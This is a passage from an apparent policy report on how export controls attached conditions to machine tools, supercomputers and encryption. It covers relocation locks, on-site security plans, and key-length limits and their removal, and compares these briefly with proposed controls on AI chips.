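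The Chinese side settled in May 2001. CATIC's Californian subsidiary, TAL Industries, pleaded no contest to one felony count of falsely certifying that the press would go to a Beijing warehouse. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *People's Republic of China Corporate Entity Waives Soverign Immunity* (2001), TAL received a $1 million fine and five years' probation. It also paid a $1.32 million civil penalty and lost its export privileges for ten years. CATIC accepted a five-year ban, but Commerce suspended all of it on condition that CATIC obeyed the rules, so the company that had bought the machines could keep buying American goods.

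Prosecutors dropped the criminal charges against McDonnell Douglas that November, and the company paid a civil fine of $2.12 million. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Imposes $2.12 Million Civil Penalty on McDonnell Douglas* (2001) called this the maximum for the alleged violations, which included false statements and breaches of licence conditions. Boeing (2001), which by then owned McDonnell Douglas, said the company was liable only for what the Chinese defendants had done, and that it had found and reported the diversion itself. GAO's chronology supports Boeing's claim that the company reported the diversion.

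The penalties totalled $4.44 million on a $5.4 million purchase, and the last was imposed seven years after the licences. The company that reported the breach paid nearly as much as the buyer's subsidiary. An exporter might well have concluded from this that looking for its machines was risky.

### Locks that stop a moved machine

Japanese makers instead built the condition into the machine, using a relocation lock. The lock stops a machine tool working after someone moves it, until the maker unlocks it. With such a lock, the six machines would not have worked when they reached Nanchang.

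Some makers were fitting these devices by early 2007, when Japan's trade ministry, METI, welcomed them in *厳正な輸出管理の実施について* (2007), a notice on strict export control. That December the Japanese maker Yamazaki Mazak announced that it was installing them on every new machine. American Machinist's *Yamazaki initiative supports social responsibility and export compliance* (2007) describes how they work. Whenever the machine is installed or moved, it will not run until the owner enters the right passcode. Each move changes the code, so the owner has to ask Mazak for a new one. The head of Mazak's American company admitted that some customers might be reluctant to buy machines with the device.

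Mazak's device senses motion, so it works indoors without any outside signal and can detect a machine leaving its floor even if the new site is next door. But it registers only that the machine has moved, so the maker must find out the new location some other way. It can also trip when nobody has moved the machine. *Manage machine tools made in Japan with precaution* (Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association, 2024) reproduces a plate warning owners that excessive vibration will also stop such machines.

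A position sensor, such as a GPS receiver, gives coordinates that the maker can compare with the approved address. But satellite signals fade inside buildings, and a reading accurate to several metres may not distinguish one workshop from the next or the ground floor from the second. Most proposals for locating AI chips instead measure how long a chip takes to reply to distant servers.

DMG MORI's *Export Control* describes how the German-Japanese manufacturer combines position sensing with a site visit. The company fits every machine with a GPS-based device that detects relocation, and the machine does not work until staff activate it. An employee responsible for export control first registers the coordinates of the planned site and the name of the colleague who will go there. The colleague can unlock the machine only after taking a new reading at the site and confirming that it matches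 the registered coordinates. If someone moves the machine without approval, it stays locked.

This procedure would catch a buyer who gave one address and used another, as CATIC did, but not one who gave the true address and lied about the purpose, because the coordinates would match. The visitor might notice missiles on the factory floor, but the machine cannot detect what it is making.

The maker or seller must also be willing to refuse to give out the code. McDonnell Douglas went to Commerce before anyone used the diverted machines, but it asked for permission to leave them at Nanchang. A seller that wants to keep a large customer may not be strict, and a lock is of little use to the government unless officials can influence who receives the code.

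### How the written promises back the lock

METI's 2010 notice on machine tools that Japan controls for nuclear reasons, *輸出貿易管理令別表第１の２の項（１２）に掲げる貨物の輸出許可等に係る事前同意について*, relaxed a consent rule for machines fitted with a lock. Normally the buyer had to promise to get the exporter's consent before moving the machine anywhere. If the machine had a lock, the buyer did not have to make that promise for moves within the same country, provided that nobody else gained ownership or use of the machine.

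In return, METI wanted commitments from the maker and the exporter. The maker had to guarantee that the lock would reliably detect any move off the floor where the machine stood, whether to another storey, another building on the same site or another factory. It also had to control the codes, disclose them to nobody else without the exporter's agreement, and consult the exporter at once whenever someone asked for one. Before agreeing, the exporter had to check that the buyer was not breaking its written assurance. A buyer who wanted to move a lathe to a new building therefore had less paperwork to do in advance, but both companies would have to approve the move before the lathe ran again.

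The lock also let METI approve sales that it would otherwise have refused. Stock sales, in which a local dealer buys controlled machines and holds them until a customer turns up, are hard to license because nobody yet knows who the end user will be. In March 2014 METI made locks a condition for stock sales to a group of countries, which opened these sales to China and India.

The requirement also covered countries where makers had previously sold machines without locks, and the industry objected. CISTEC's *東南アジア向けストック販売に関する規制強化の見直しについて* (2015), a letter from a Japanese industry body that advises exporters, asked METI to exempt seven places, including Taiwan, Thailand and Singapore. Members had complained that the device would make small lathes too expensive to compete. Only certain people could enter the code, so firms without a local service network also had to send someone from Japan. CISTEC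 reported that METI had acted because dealers' customers kept breaking their written assurances, and argued that METI should penalise only the dealers responsible.

A few years later the breaches were still common. In 2021 the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association and CISTEC told METI in *移設検知装置のインセンティブに関する要望* that machine tools accounted for most violations of written assurances, in which a user had moved, resold or re-exported a machine without asking. They wanted METI to stop treating a case as a violation if the lock had tripped and the machine could not run. The exporter would prove this with three photographs of the whole machine, the lock's status on its display and the serial number.

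They argued that a locked machine cannot make weapons parts and so creates no security risk. That holds while the machine stays locked, but a photograph records only one moment, and someone who has already moved a machine without permission may also give a false reason when asking for the code. METI would have had good reason to want to know about the move anyway. The request suggests that locks have had some effect. Owners still moved machines despite their promises, but in at least some cases the machine would not run and they had to go back to the supplier.

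The threat to withdraw service gives owners another reason to comply. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024) warns that METI may refuse new purchases to a user who breaks an assurance. The user may also lose service on its other Japanese machines, even those it has kept within the rules, so a factory with twenty of them has a lot to lose by moving one improperly.

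### The work a lock creates for the maker

For as long as a locked machine lasts, its maker has to keep a record of where it belongs, control the codes, answer requests and judge whether an explanation is true. Suppose a maker has 50,000 locked machines in use and owners move each one once in ten years on average, which makes 5,000 requests a year. If every request requires a visit that takes two days with travel, the company spends 10,000 working days a year on unlocking, the work of about 45 full-time employees.

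Some makers will look for cheaper options than visiting each machine, such as accepting photographs or letting dealers enter the codes. Each of these gives more people a chance to unlock a machine in the wrong place. If the maker goes bankrupt, honest owners may be unable to get a code, and if it pulls out of a country, it may have no staff left there to make the visits.

### Machine tools in Russian arms factories

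Russia's arms industry is the hardest recent test of these controls. StateWatch, a Ukrainian research group, reported in 2025 that Ukrainian military intelligence had identified 1,400 Western machine tools at 160 Russian weapons plants. DMG Mori had made more of them than any other company. Ukrainian intelligence added 50 more pieces of foreign equipment to its public list in January 2026, according to ArmyInform's *DIU releases data on fifty foreign machine tools* (2026).

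Most of those machines are weak evidence about whether relocation locks work. StateWatch estimated that 80 percent of the 1,400, or about 1,120, had probably arrived before the full-scale invasion of February 2022. UNITED24 Media's *Siemens and Fanuc Left Russia* shows rows of machines by the Japanese maker Okuma at the Kalashnikov arms plant in 2017. A relocation lock doesn't stop a machine from being used where the maker installed it, even if the government that approved the sale later changes its mind about the country. It also doesn't prevent machines from being made inside the buyer's country. DMG Mori had its own factory in Ulyanovsk, and StateWatch reports that in 2024, after the company had lost the plant, it resumed making machines for the Russian arms industry.

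The maker can still refuse spare parts and repairs, which should matter more as the machines age. DMG Mori announced its withdrawal in 2022 and later repeated that it had ended production, sales and service at the start of the war, but Agentstvo's *One of the world's largest machine tool manufacturers might have been supplying* (2024) cites documents that cast doubt on this.

The other 20 percent, and the machines that have arrived since, are more relevant to whether conditions hold. Ukrainian analysts of customs data counted more than 22,000 foreign computer numerical control (CNC) machines, in which a computer directs the cutting, and components entering Russia in 2023 and 2024, as Moiseienko (2025) reported in *Russia imported over 22,000 foreign-made CNC machines & components*. The total combines parts with whole machines and includes goods from countries that never restricted them.

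StateWatch's *"Lost" Machines* (2025) traced hundreds of lathes by the Japanese maker Tsugami, worth $62 million, that reached Russia despite Japan's restrictions, many of them through Chinese suppliers. In August 2025, Ukraine's sanctions coordinator said that Japan's trade ministry, METI, had itself uncovered sales of high-precision equipment to Russia through Chinese companies (Prots, *Japan says Russian military obtained banned machine tools via Chinese firms*, 2025).

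Many of these machines may never have had a lock. The research group C4ADS found that Russia was buying second-hand Tsugami machines from China, and Militarnyi's *Moscow Acquires Used CNC Machines from China for Arms Production* describes a 2001 model, six years older than Mazak's announcement. Machine tools can last so long that locks on new machines will take decades to cover the second-hand market. ZN.UA's *Machine tools for Iskanders* reports that Russian plants were also still acquiring machines with German and Japanese controllers, the computers that direct the cutting, in 2025 and 2026. If a machine builder fits another firm's controller to its own product, a lock depends on the builder, not the controller's maker.

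DMG Mori's exports are harder to explain in this way. Ukrainska Pravda's *Machine tools for war* (2026) cites customs data showing that at least $1.2 million of equipment from the company's Polish factory reached Russia between the invasion and November 2024. The investigative outlet VSquare describes Turkish intermediaries who arrange transport, declarations and payment.

DMG Mori says it fits a relocation device to every machine, so a machine that reached Russia through Turkey should not have run there. Perhaps some of the equipment had no lock, or someone obtained an unlock code by deception, or the machines are standing idle. Someone may also have defeated the locks, which would not be surprising given how valuable a working machine is to an arms factory in wartime. Customs data show that a machine crossed a border, but not whether it ever ran again. To find out, someone would have to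 compare the maker's records of which machines it had unlocked, where and for whom, with the serial numbers in the Russian plants.

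## Did on-site safeguards work for supercomputers?

A relocation lock can stop a machine tool from running in the wrong place, but it does not reveal what the owner makes with the tool. With supercomputers, the fastest computers of their day, the US government tried to control how buyers used them. In the 1980s it began allowing some sales only under a security plan, which set out who could use the computer, for what purposes, and what records the buyer had to keep. This is the closest precedent for controls on AI chips, because in both cases the same hardware can serve a weather office or a weapons designer, and the work leaves no physical product for an inspector to examine.

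### What a security plan required

American rules rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, an estimate of a machine's peak performance. In 1988 any computer of 195 MTOPS or more counted as a supercomputer.

The buyer signed the security plan, and sometimes its government certified it too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Sample of a "Standard" Security Safeguard Plan (SSP)*, which dates from 2006 or later, gives the full wording. The buyer must keep the computer in a secure building and run software that admits only approved people, limits their usage and logs it. Security staff must arrange round-the-clock monitoring, approve every user, change passwords at unpredictable intervals, inspect programs and remove any that do not conform to the licence, and keep the logs for at least two years. The buyer needs US permission to move the computer to another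 user, make it faster by upgrading it or linking it to others, or allow programs to be run on it remotely. US officials may inspect at short notice, analyse any program that has run, and check the logs and the list of users.

In the 1990s, officials could choose from up to 36 licence conditions for supercomputers, according to the House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers* (1999), part of its inquiry into China's acquisition of American technology. These included daily log checks and quarterly audits by an independent consultant.

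Sometimes the supplier's own staff did the checking. The Next Platform, a trade publication, describes an IBM employee in China who became "sort of like a supercomputer policeman" for a weather-forecasting computer that IBM had built. The US government required an American citizen to check the logs, which recorded every program run, and the employee's findings went into quarterly reports. Such checks were probably not very deep. In its 1996 *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations*, the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, estimated that the paperwork would take five minutes for each log and thirty minutes for each monthly report.

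### The Cray at India's weather centre

India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. American officials worried that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier, or that India would use the computer for weapons. After a year of deadlock, the two sides reached a tentative agreement on safeguards in December 1986, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* (1986). They kept the terms secret, but observers widely believed that Washington had dropped its demands for surprise inspections and for Americans to operate the computer. India had objected to both as infringements of its sovereignty.

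The governments signed in October 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reported that India had asked for a two-processor Cray X-MP/24 and settled for the single-processor X-MP/14, in a deal worth $20 million. The United States therefore relied on a weaker machine as well as on the safeguards. India's National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting (NCMRWF) dedicated the computer on 25 March 1989.

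India did accept some American presence. Martin and Raghuram wrote in *Fray over Cray*, an Indian magazine article, that the computer was under direct US security until 1994.

The best evidence that the safeguards worked is an Indian complaint. In May 1992 the Times of India reported that the weather centre had turned away aeronautical engineers who wanted to make "urgent calculations" for a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Stuart Auerbach recounted this in a 1993 news article, reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021). Cray cited the episode because it wanted to sell India another computer, but the Indian press had no obvious reason to invent a refusal. The episode shows that the controls stopped people who asked openly, but it is no evidence about anyone who might have used the computer under a false description.

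### What the logs could show

The weather Cray had one processor, so it could do at most 24 hours of processing a day. Suppose one day's log listed a five-hour forecast, twelve hours of research jobs and seven idle hours. If a guard saw the computer working during the hours listed as idle, someone had probably removed an entry. The log would also show an unfamiliar user, or a researcher whose usage had suddenly tripled.

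It would not show what the twelve hours of research were for. Models of the atmosphere and of air flowing over a wing both solve equations of fluid motion, so a missile designer with a meteorologist's account could run a job of ordinary length under an ordinary name. To catch this, an inspector would have to read and understand both the program and its input data. The House Select Committee cites officials at the American nuclear weapons laboratories who thought it was easy to conceal how a computer was being used. Inspectors could examine the computer's internal data, but this was expensive and intrusive and required expert analysis.

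A computer's administrators can usually edit its logs, so the logs are also only as reliable as those people. An outside guard therefore had some value even without knowing any meteorology. Some proposals for AI chips would have the hardware sign its own usage records, making them harder to alter.

By 1998 the US government had largely stopped checking how exported supercomputers were used. Commerce officials told GAO that they might have reviewed logs in the past but no longer did. They had made no short-notice visits and were not monitoring any exported computer remotely. They regarded compliance with the security plans as the exporter's responsibility.

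### How India got round the restrictions

The restrictions also gave India a reason to do without American machines. Cray built a second computer, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but the US government spent two years arguing over how to prevent its diversion. India gave up in December 1992, and the $10 million machine stayed in Cray's factory.

Meanwhile, Indian engineers had built the Param, which linked up to 256 small, readily available processors. According to Auerbach, the latest model was 28 times as powerful as the undelivered Cray and cost $350,000, and the government could use it in its nuclear programme without restriction. That comparison probably overstates the Param's advantage. Martin and Raghuram noted that its buyers had to adapt their own programs. An engineer who had helped move the weather centre's forecasting software to the Param said that the results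 were inexact and the performance unstable. The head of the Param project disputed this.

### Diverted computers in the 1990s

By the mid-1990s, manufacturers were getting supercomputer performance from much smaller machines with several ordinary processors. In January 1996 the Bureau of Export Administration removed the word "supercomputer" from its rules and sorted countries into four tiers. The third tier contained 50 countries, including China, India, Israel and Russia. Exporters needed a licence to sell a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a military or weapons-related buyer there, but could sell civilian buyers up to 7,000 MTOPS without one. The exporter decided which kind of buyer it had, and security plans became optional.

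The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* describes one consequence of raising the performance limit. An American review panel had voted against selling Israel a Cray because the computer would go to a site closed to outsiders, which Cray called "a black hole". Once the limit rose to 7,000 MTOPS, the machine no longer needed a security plan and the sale could proceed.

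Russia's nuclear weapons laboratories took advantage of the new rules more directly. In late 1995, according to GAO, two American manufacturers applied for licences to sell computers to the laboratories at Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70. Press reports named IBM and Convex as the applicants and gave the purpose as pollution monitoring. The US government blocked the sales by returning the applications, saying it needed to know more about the intended use.

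Russia then obtained computers by other routes. The Arms Control Association reports that Silicon Graphics sent four computers worth $650,000 to Chelyabinsk-70 in September 1996 without a licence. Arzamas-16 obtained IBM machines through European middlemen. Russian officials at first admitted to one IBM machine, but the Jamestown Foundation's *Expose About Russian Purchase of Advanced U.S. Computers* cites a New York Times finding that there were 16. Russia's atomic energy ministry said openly that the computers would help maintain its nuclear weapons.

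The purchases mattered because Russia had little comparable equipment. GAO thought it unlikely that the laboratories had previously owned anything above about 3,500 MTOPS. Linking its new computers would give Chelyabinsk-70 about 9,000 MTOPS, and other purchases the minister described could raise this to about 14,000.

In the Chinese case, a Hong Kong reseller for the American company Sun Microsystems sold a computer to a civilian institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences on 26 December 1996. Before delivery, someone resold it to the Changsha Science and Technology Institute, which received it in March 1997. When a Commerce official learned of the sale, he asked the American embassy about the institute and passed the answer to Sun, which began trying to recover the computer. China's trade ministry first denied any military connection. It later told the embassy that the real buyer was the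 Yuanwang Corporation, reportedly part of the commission that ran China's defence industry, and that the statements given to Sun about the computer's use were fictitious.

The ministry also said it would not help to recover the computer, but the machine was back in the United States on 6 November 1997, about eight months after delivery. The House Select Committee does not explain why the buyer gave it up. The committee records no recovery in the Russian cases. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 to 17 counts over the sales to Arzamas-16 and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million, while the investigation of Silicon Graphics was still open.

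These buyers' computers were exported without a licence, and so without a security plan or any other safeguards. The cases are evidence against letting exporters judge their own customers, but they provide little evidence of how well guards and logs would have worked at Chelyabinsk-70, although it is hard to imagine Russia letting Americans inspect programs there.

### The duty to visit every computer

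Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998, which became law on 18 November 1997. Exporters now had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in the third tier. If another agency objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The act also required Commerce to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS exported to those countries, whether licensed or not.

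The notices did some good. GAO counted 938 by March 1999. Agencies let 828 of the exports proceed and required licence applications for 101. Commerce approved 16 of the applications, denied six and returned 79, which in effect blocked them. Nine of the 101 were for buyers who had earlier received American computers without a licence. The 16 licences barred resale without permission, required a security plan and made the exporter verify installation.

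The visits went less well. These are GAO's figures for the act's first year, to 17 November 1998:

| Destination | Computers exported | Computers checked | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| Egypt | 11 | 2 | 18% |
| 13 other countries | 24 | 7 | 29% |
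| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

China accounted for two thirds of the missing checks. It did not accept American visits until an arrangement in June 1998, and then refused them for the 105 computers that had arrived between the passage of the act and that arrangement. Another 82 arrived later without the Chinese end-user certificate that the arrangement called for, which Commerce did not require exporters to obtain until February 1999. The House Select Committee thought the arrangement useless because China treated American requests as non-binding, wanted its own ministry to carry out the checks, and allowed none more than six months after a computer arrived.

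Outside China, Commerce checked 103 of 199 computers in the first year, a far higher share than it checked of licensed goods in general a few years later. Its officers recorded the serial number, looked for upgrades, and asked who had remote access and why. They also considered whether security seemed too strict for a commercial site. Commerce rated all 104 completed checks favourable. But a still-open check found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user, so the visits could detect diversion.

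As with other goods, how supercomputers were used was harder to check than where they were. GAO told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in May 2000 that visits "as traditionally conducted" did not verify end use.

The Commerce Department complained that the duty diverted agents from investigations, and predicted that falling prices and rising performance would soon make it impossible to fulfil. GAO replied that the department could not say when that would happen, or name any other check it had dropped for lack of staff.

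### How the threshold fell behind

Commerce was right about the direction. The limits below which buyers in the third tier needed no licence rose quickly:

| Announced | Civilian buyers | Military buyers |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 MTOPS | 2,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | 6,500 MTOPS |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | 12,500 MTOPS |

The July 1999 change kept the threshold for required visits at 2,000 MTOPS. The Bureau of Industry and Security said at the time that companies planned to sell single chips faster than that by early 2000, and that tens of thousands of computers once classed as high-performance would soon be available. If 10,000 of them had gone to the listed countries, most would have been ordinary office machines, and a pair of agents making 25 checks a week would have needed almost eight years to see them all.

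Buyers could also combine computers that were individually below the limit. In February 2000, according to GAO, civilian buyers in China and Russia could import processors of up to 3,500 MTOPS without a licence. Eight of these total 28,000 MTOPS, well over the limit for a complete machine, though linked processors rarely deliver the full sum and the work has to be split between them. A 1995 assessment for the Defense Department, summarised by the House Select Committee, estimated that with six months to a year of work, users could link systems totalling 40,000 to 80,000 MTOPS and get roughly the performance of one 20,000 MTOPS computer on a particular problem. That delay might have mattered to a small weapons programme, but less to a government with many programmers.

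GAO doubted that officials had shown the lower limits to be unenforceable. The officials called the computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable" without defining either term, and relied on manufacturers' forecasts of their next processors, not on actual sales. American companies supplied most of the processors and dominated the foreign market for the more powerful machines, so the United States had more control over supply than officials claimed. But to use that control, officials would have had to license the processors themselves, which also went into ordinary computers. GAO instead urged them to work out which military uses mattered and how much computing power each one needed.

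In April 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted a new formula for rating computers and deleted the section of the rules devoted to high-performance computers, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The security plan requirement remained, and was still in a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile checked in August 2026. But BIS's guidance after the change, *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, asked most commercial buyers only for a signed certification, not the full set of guards, logs and inspections.

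## What became of the conditions on encryption?

Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It was hard to control from the start, whereas supercomputers became harder to control as ordinary machines caught up with them. The software can be copied for free without removing the original, so an inspector who finds it at the approved site learns nothing about copies elsewhere. It is also very hard to tell what the software is being used for, because without the key a scrambled bank transfer looks much like a scrambled order for missile parts.

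Until the end of 1996 the US government classed most encryption products as munitions, and the State Department licensed their export. President Clinton then moved licensing of civilian products to the Commerce Department but kept strict controls, arguing that strong encryption abroad could harm national security and help international criminals. Officials could not watch the users, so they mostly tried to build the conditions into the products.

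### Short keys for foreign buyers

An encryption key is a secret number, and an attacker can always try every possible one. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A machine that tests ten million keys a second would need about 30 hours to try every 40-bit key, 228 years for every 56-bit key and roughly a trillion trillion years for every 128-bit key. For much of the 1990s, American companies could sell mass-market software abroad only with keys of about 40 bits, so some made a weak version for export and a strong one for the American market.

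Officials enforced the limit before the sale. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), the bureau reviewed a 40-bit product once, in as little as seven days, and could then release it for general sale. It did not need to check the buyers, because everyone abroad got the same weak product. The main drawback was that foreign hospitals got no better protection than smugglers.

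The strong version still had to stay in the United States. The bureau treated offering it on a website as an export unless the operator took precautions, such as checking that each requesting computer was in the United States, warning the user about the law and getting an acknowledgement. But any American customer could pass on a copy, and one copy was enough to supply the rest of the world. The bureau also required a licence to send source code, the human-readable text of a program, abroad on a diskette, but not to send the same code as a printed book.

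### Keys that the government could recover

The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip in April 1993. The chip, meant mainly for telephones, offered 80-bit encryption that the government could decrypt. Each chip had its own permanent key, and two federal agencies each held one part of a copy. During a call, the chip sent data that identified it and contained the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's permanent key. Officials with legal authority could obtain both parts of the permanent key, decrypt the call's key and listen.

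Use of the Clipper chip was voluntary, though the administration made Clipper devices easier to export than other strong encryption. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. Few people outside the US government bought a Clipper device. The chip would probably have sold badly even without Blaze's finding, because foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone whose keys the US government held. Chinese officials now raise a similar objection to the possibility of hidden functions in American AI chips.

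In 1996 the administration tried again, this time with software and private companies. A product with "key recovery" let officials read a user's data under legal authority without the user's cooperation or knowledge. Exporters could sell such products to most countries after one review if they named an acceptable organisation to hold the keys. That organisation could be the exporter itself.

Few products with a recovery feature existed yet, so for two years from January 1997 the Bureau of Export Administration let companies export 56-bit products without one if they promised to develop or market products that had it. Each company had to submit a detailed business plan, and every six months the bureau would renew its permission only if it had met the plan's milestones. The bureau estimated that a plan would take 40 hours to prepare and each progress report eight.

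The reviews gave officials influence over sellers, who needed a new decision twice a year, but not over foreign customers, who could decline to buy products with key recovery. The bureau did not plan to take back 56-bit products that customers had already bought. After the two years, exporters could continue servicing those products and could apply to sell more to the same customers. By January 2000, a company could export many 56-bit products without a licence after a single review, and did not have to promise anything about key recovery.

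### Strong encryption for approved servers

Banks needed stronger encryption than a 40-bit key provided, and the government was willing to allow it. But web browsers used the same general-purpose protocol, SSL (the predecessor of TLS), to protect every kind of site. If the browser maker exported strong SSL for banking, customers could use it for everything else.

Netscape and Microsoft solved this by making the browser check whom it was talking to. Weinstein, Weinstein and Elgamal, in *SSL step-up*, a Netscape patent, describe the process:

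1. The browser and the server agree on weak, export-strength encryption, and the server sends its certificate, a signed digital document that identifies it.
2. The browser looks for a special marker in the certificate and traces the signature back to the company that issued it.
3. It compares that issuer with a built-in list of issuers approved by the government, which the customer cannot edit.
4. If the server passes, the two sides negotiate again with strong encryption before sending any data. Otherwise they carry on with the weak kind.

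The browser had to negotiate twice because SSL required it to list the encryption it would accept before it had received the certificate. Microsoft (1997) launched its version, Server Gated Cryptography, for online banking with 128-bit keys. Someone in Brazil with an export browser would therefore have had 128-bit protection at an approved bank's site and weak protection at an ordinary online shop.

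The certificate issuers decided who qualified. According to *Understanding Server Gated Cryptography*, they signed contracts promising to give the special certificates only to authorised users, such as financial institutions. The scheme was an early technical limit on encryption by end user, and it needed no inspectors. Two smugglers with export browsers could each bank securely, but could not set up a strongly encrypted site for each other without a certificate that an issuer had promised not to give them.

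A certificate showed only who ran the server, so an approved bank could have sent anything over the connection. The user's copy of the browser was a bigger weakness. The University of Cambridge's *Server Gated Cryptography* notes that the export versions already contained the strong encryption, disabled by default. Programmers outside the United States soon gave away a tool that enabled it for every site. One person's work can unlock every copy of a program, whereas defeating the relocation lock on a machine tool frees only that machine.

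### One review, then reports

In September 1999 the White House announced a new encryption export policy, which took effect on 14 January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let American companies export encryption with keys of any length to non-government buyers almost anywhere, after one technical review. If the bureau raised no objection within 30 days of a complete request, the company could ship. Exports to embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea remained banned.

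The bureau also removed a rule that had limited some exports to use in a foreign firm's internal business, a condition officials had no practical way to check. The special permissions for banks, health organisations and online merchants were merged into the general one, which left the approved-server scheme with little purpose.

Sellers still generally needed a licence to supply encryption to foreign governments, except for "retail" products such as common operating systems. Companies offering non-retail encryption software for download had to block foreign government addresses, such as those ending in ".mil", and make users confirm that they were not acting for a foreign government. An official with a private internet account could easily have passed these checks. In October 2000 a further rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items*, dropped both the government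 distinction and the 30-day wait for European Union members and eight other countries.

The bureau replaced the old conditions with twice-yearly reports from sellers. A seller gave the name and address of each direct customer and the quantity supplied, and named the distributor if the sale went through one. It had to name the final customer only if it already collected that information in the normal course of business. Sellers did not have to report retail sales to individual consumers or anonymous free downloads, so the reports left out the channels through which software spreads most easily.

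Much of this system survives. In 2021 BIS, as the bureau is now called, stopped requiring exporters to send email notices for some published source code and to file annual reports for many mass-market products, according to *Spring Cleaning* (2021), a summary by the law firm Goodwin. The table gives the main duties in BIS's regulation *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* as of 2025.

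| Product | Before export | After export |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary products not listed below | The seller classifies the product itself | An annual report of newly classified products, with exceptions for many mass-market ones |
| Encryption chips and software libraries for use in other products | The seller asks BIS to classify the product | No routine report, but the seller must keep records |
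| High-capacity network equipment, unpublished source code, products customised for governments, tools for breaking into or analysing networks | The seller asks BIS to classify the product, and for many buyers must wait 30 days | A sales report every six months naming customers and quantities |

The half-yearly reports are due on 1 August and 1 February. They do not cover sales to Australia, Canada or the United Kingdom, although BIS's guidance page, *Semi-annual sales reports*, mentions only the Canadian exemption. The instructions for the annual report, BIS's *Self-Classification Report for Encryption Items*, were still in the regulations in August 2026.

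A few limits on users and uses also remain. A buyer may not pass the more sensitive products to a government user in the same country without authorisation. Sellers may not export hacking tools under the general permission if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use them on a computer system without its owner's consent. This restriction depends on what the seller knew at the time of export, so a seller has not broken it if an honest-looking customer turns to crime a year later.

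### Why limits on use fell away

US export law had procedures for relaxing controls on goods that buyers could get elsewhere. In 1996 President Clinton excluded encryption from these procedures. He declared that exports could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" from foreign suppliers, and that the evidence was too secret for courts to review. This kept the controls legally intact, but it did not stop foreign programmers from writing strong encryption or foreign customers from using it, so the American limits mostly reduced American sales.

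European governments added to the pressure. American companies feared that the European Union would let encryption move freely among its members and certain other countries, giving European rivals a large open market. In its January 2000 rule, the Bureau of Export Administration promised to respond if that happened. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019), a study of export controls on cyber tools, reports that the EU abolished its internal controls in 2000 and that the Clinton administration then loosened its rules for EU members and other Western countries. The bureau carried out its promise in the October 2000 rule.

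Once a programmer had posted source code on the internet, nobody could attach an enforceable condition to its use, because there was no sale and no list of recipients. The January 2000 rule therefore let anyone publish most encryption source code without review if they sent the bureau the web address or a copy, which the bureau estimated would take five minutes. The bureau also agreed that posting code where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly exporting it to an embargoed country.

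Courts were also questioning the controls. The bureau had long argued that it controlled encryption software because of what the software could do, not because of any ideas it expressed. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel rejected that argument in a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, ruling that the licence requirement for publishing source code was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew the ruling to hear the case again, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision. In April 2000 another appeals court held, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the US constitution protects source code as speech, but it did not strike down the controls. The cases probably had more to do with the generous treatment of published code than with the opening of commercial sales, on which industry had more influence.

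The duties on sellers avoided most of these problems. A company knows what it has built and whom it has invoiced, and if it is American, a US court can punish it for lying. Each half-yearly report took an estimated four hours, a burden light enough to tolerate. The reviews themselves may also be useful to the government. Companies send copies of their requests to an encryption coordinator at Fort Meade, Maryland, home of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US. NSA staff can therefore learn how a product works before it spreads, even though the rules give them almost no control over who uses it afterwards.

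### The weak modes that stayed behind

SSL and early versions of TLS included export-grade modes so that American software could comply with the rules. After 2000 nobody needed them, but many servers kept accepting them for compatibility with old software. On 3 March 2015 researchers announced a flaw they called FREAK. Bugs in many browsers, including Safari and Internet Explorer, allowed an attacker who could intercept a connection to force it into the weak mode and break the encryption.

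Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), at the University of Michigan, scanned the internet and found that 36.7 percent of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted the old mode. The cryptographer Matthew Green's *Attack of the week* (2015) lists the sites of the NSA, the White House and the US tax service among the vulnerable, along with the FBI's page for reporting tips. The condition was meant to keep foreign communications readable, but it was still leaving American communications exposed fifteen years after the government dropped it.

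The leftover modes also exposed an election to interference. *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) reports that a server connected with the Australian state's online voting system accepted export-grade keys when FREAK became public, less than two weeks before voting began. An attacker could have altered what passed over a connection to that server, though this is not evidence that anyone did.

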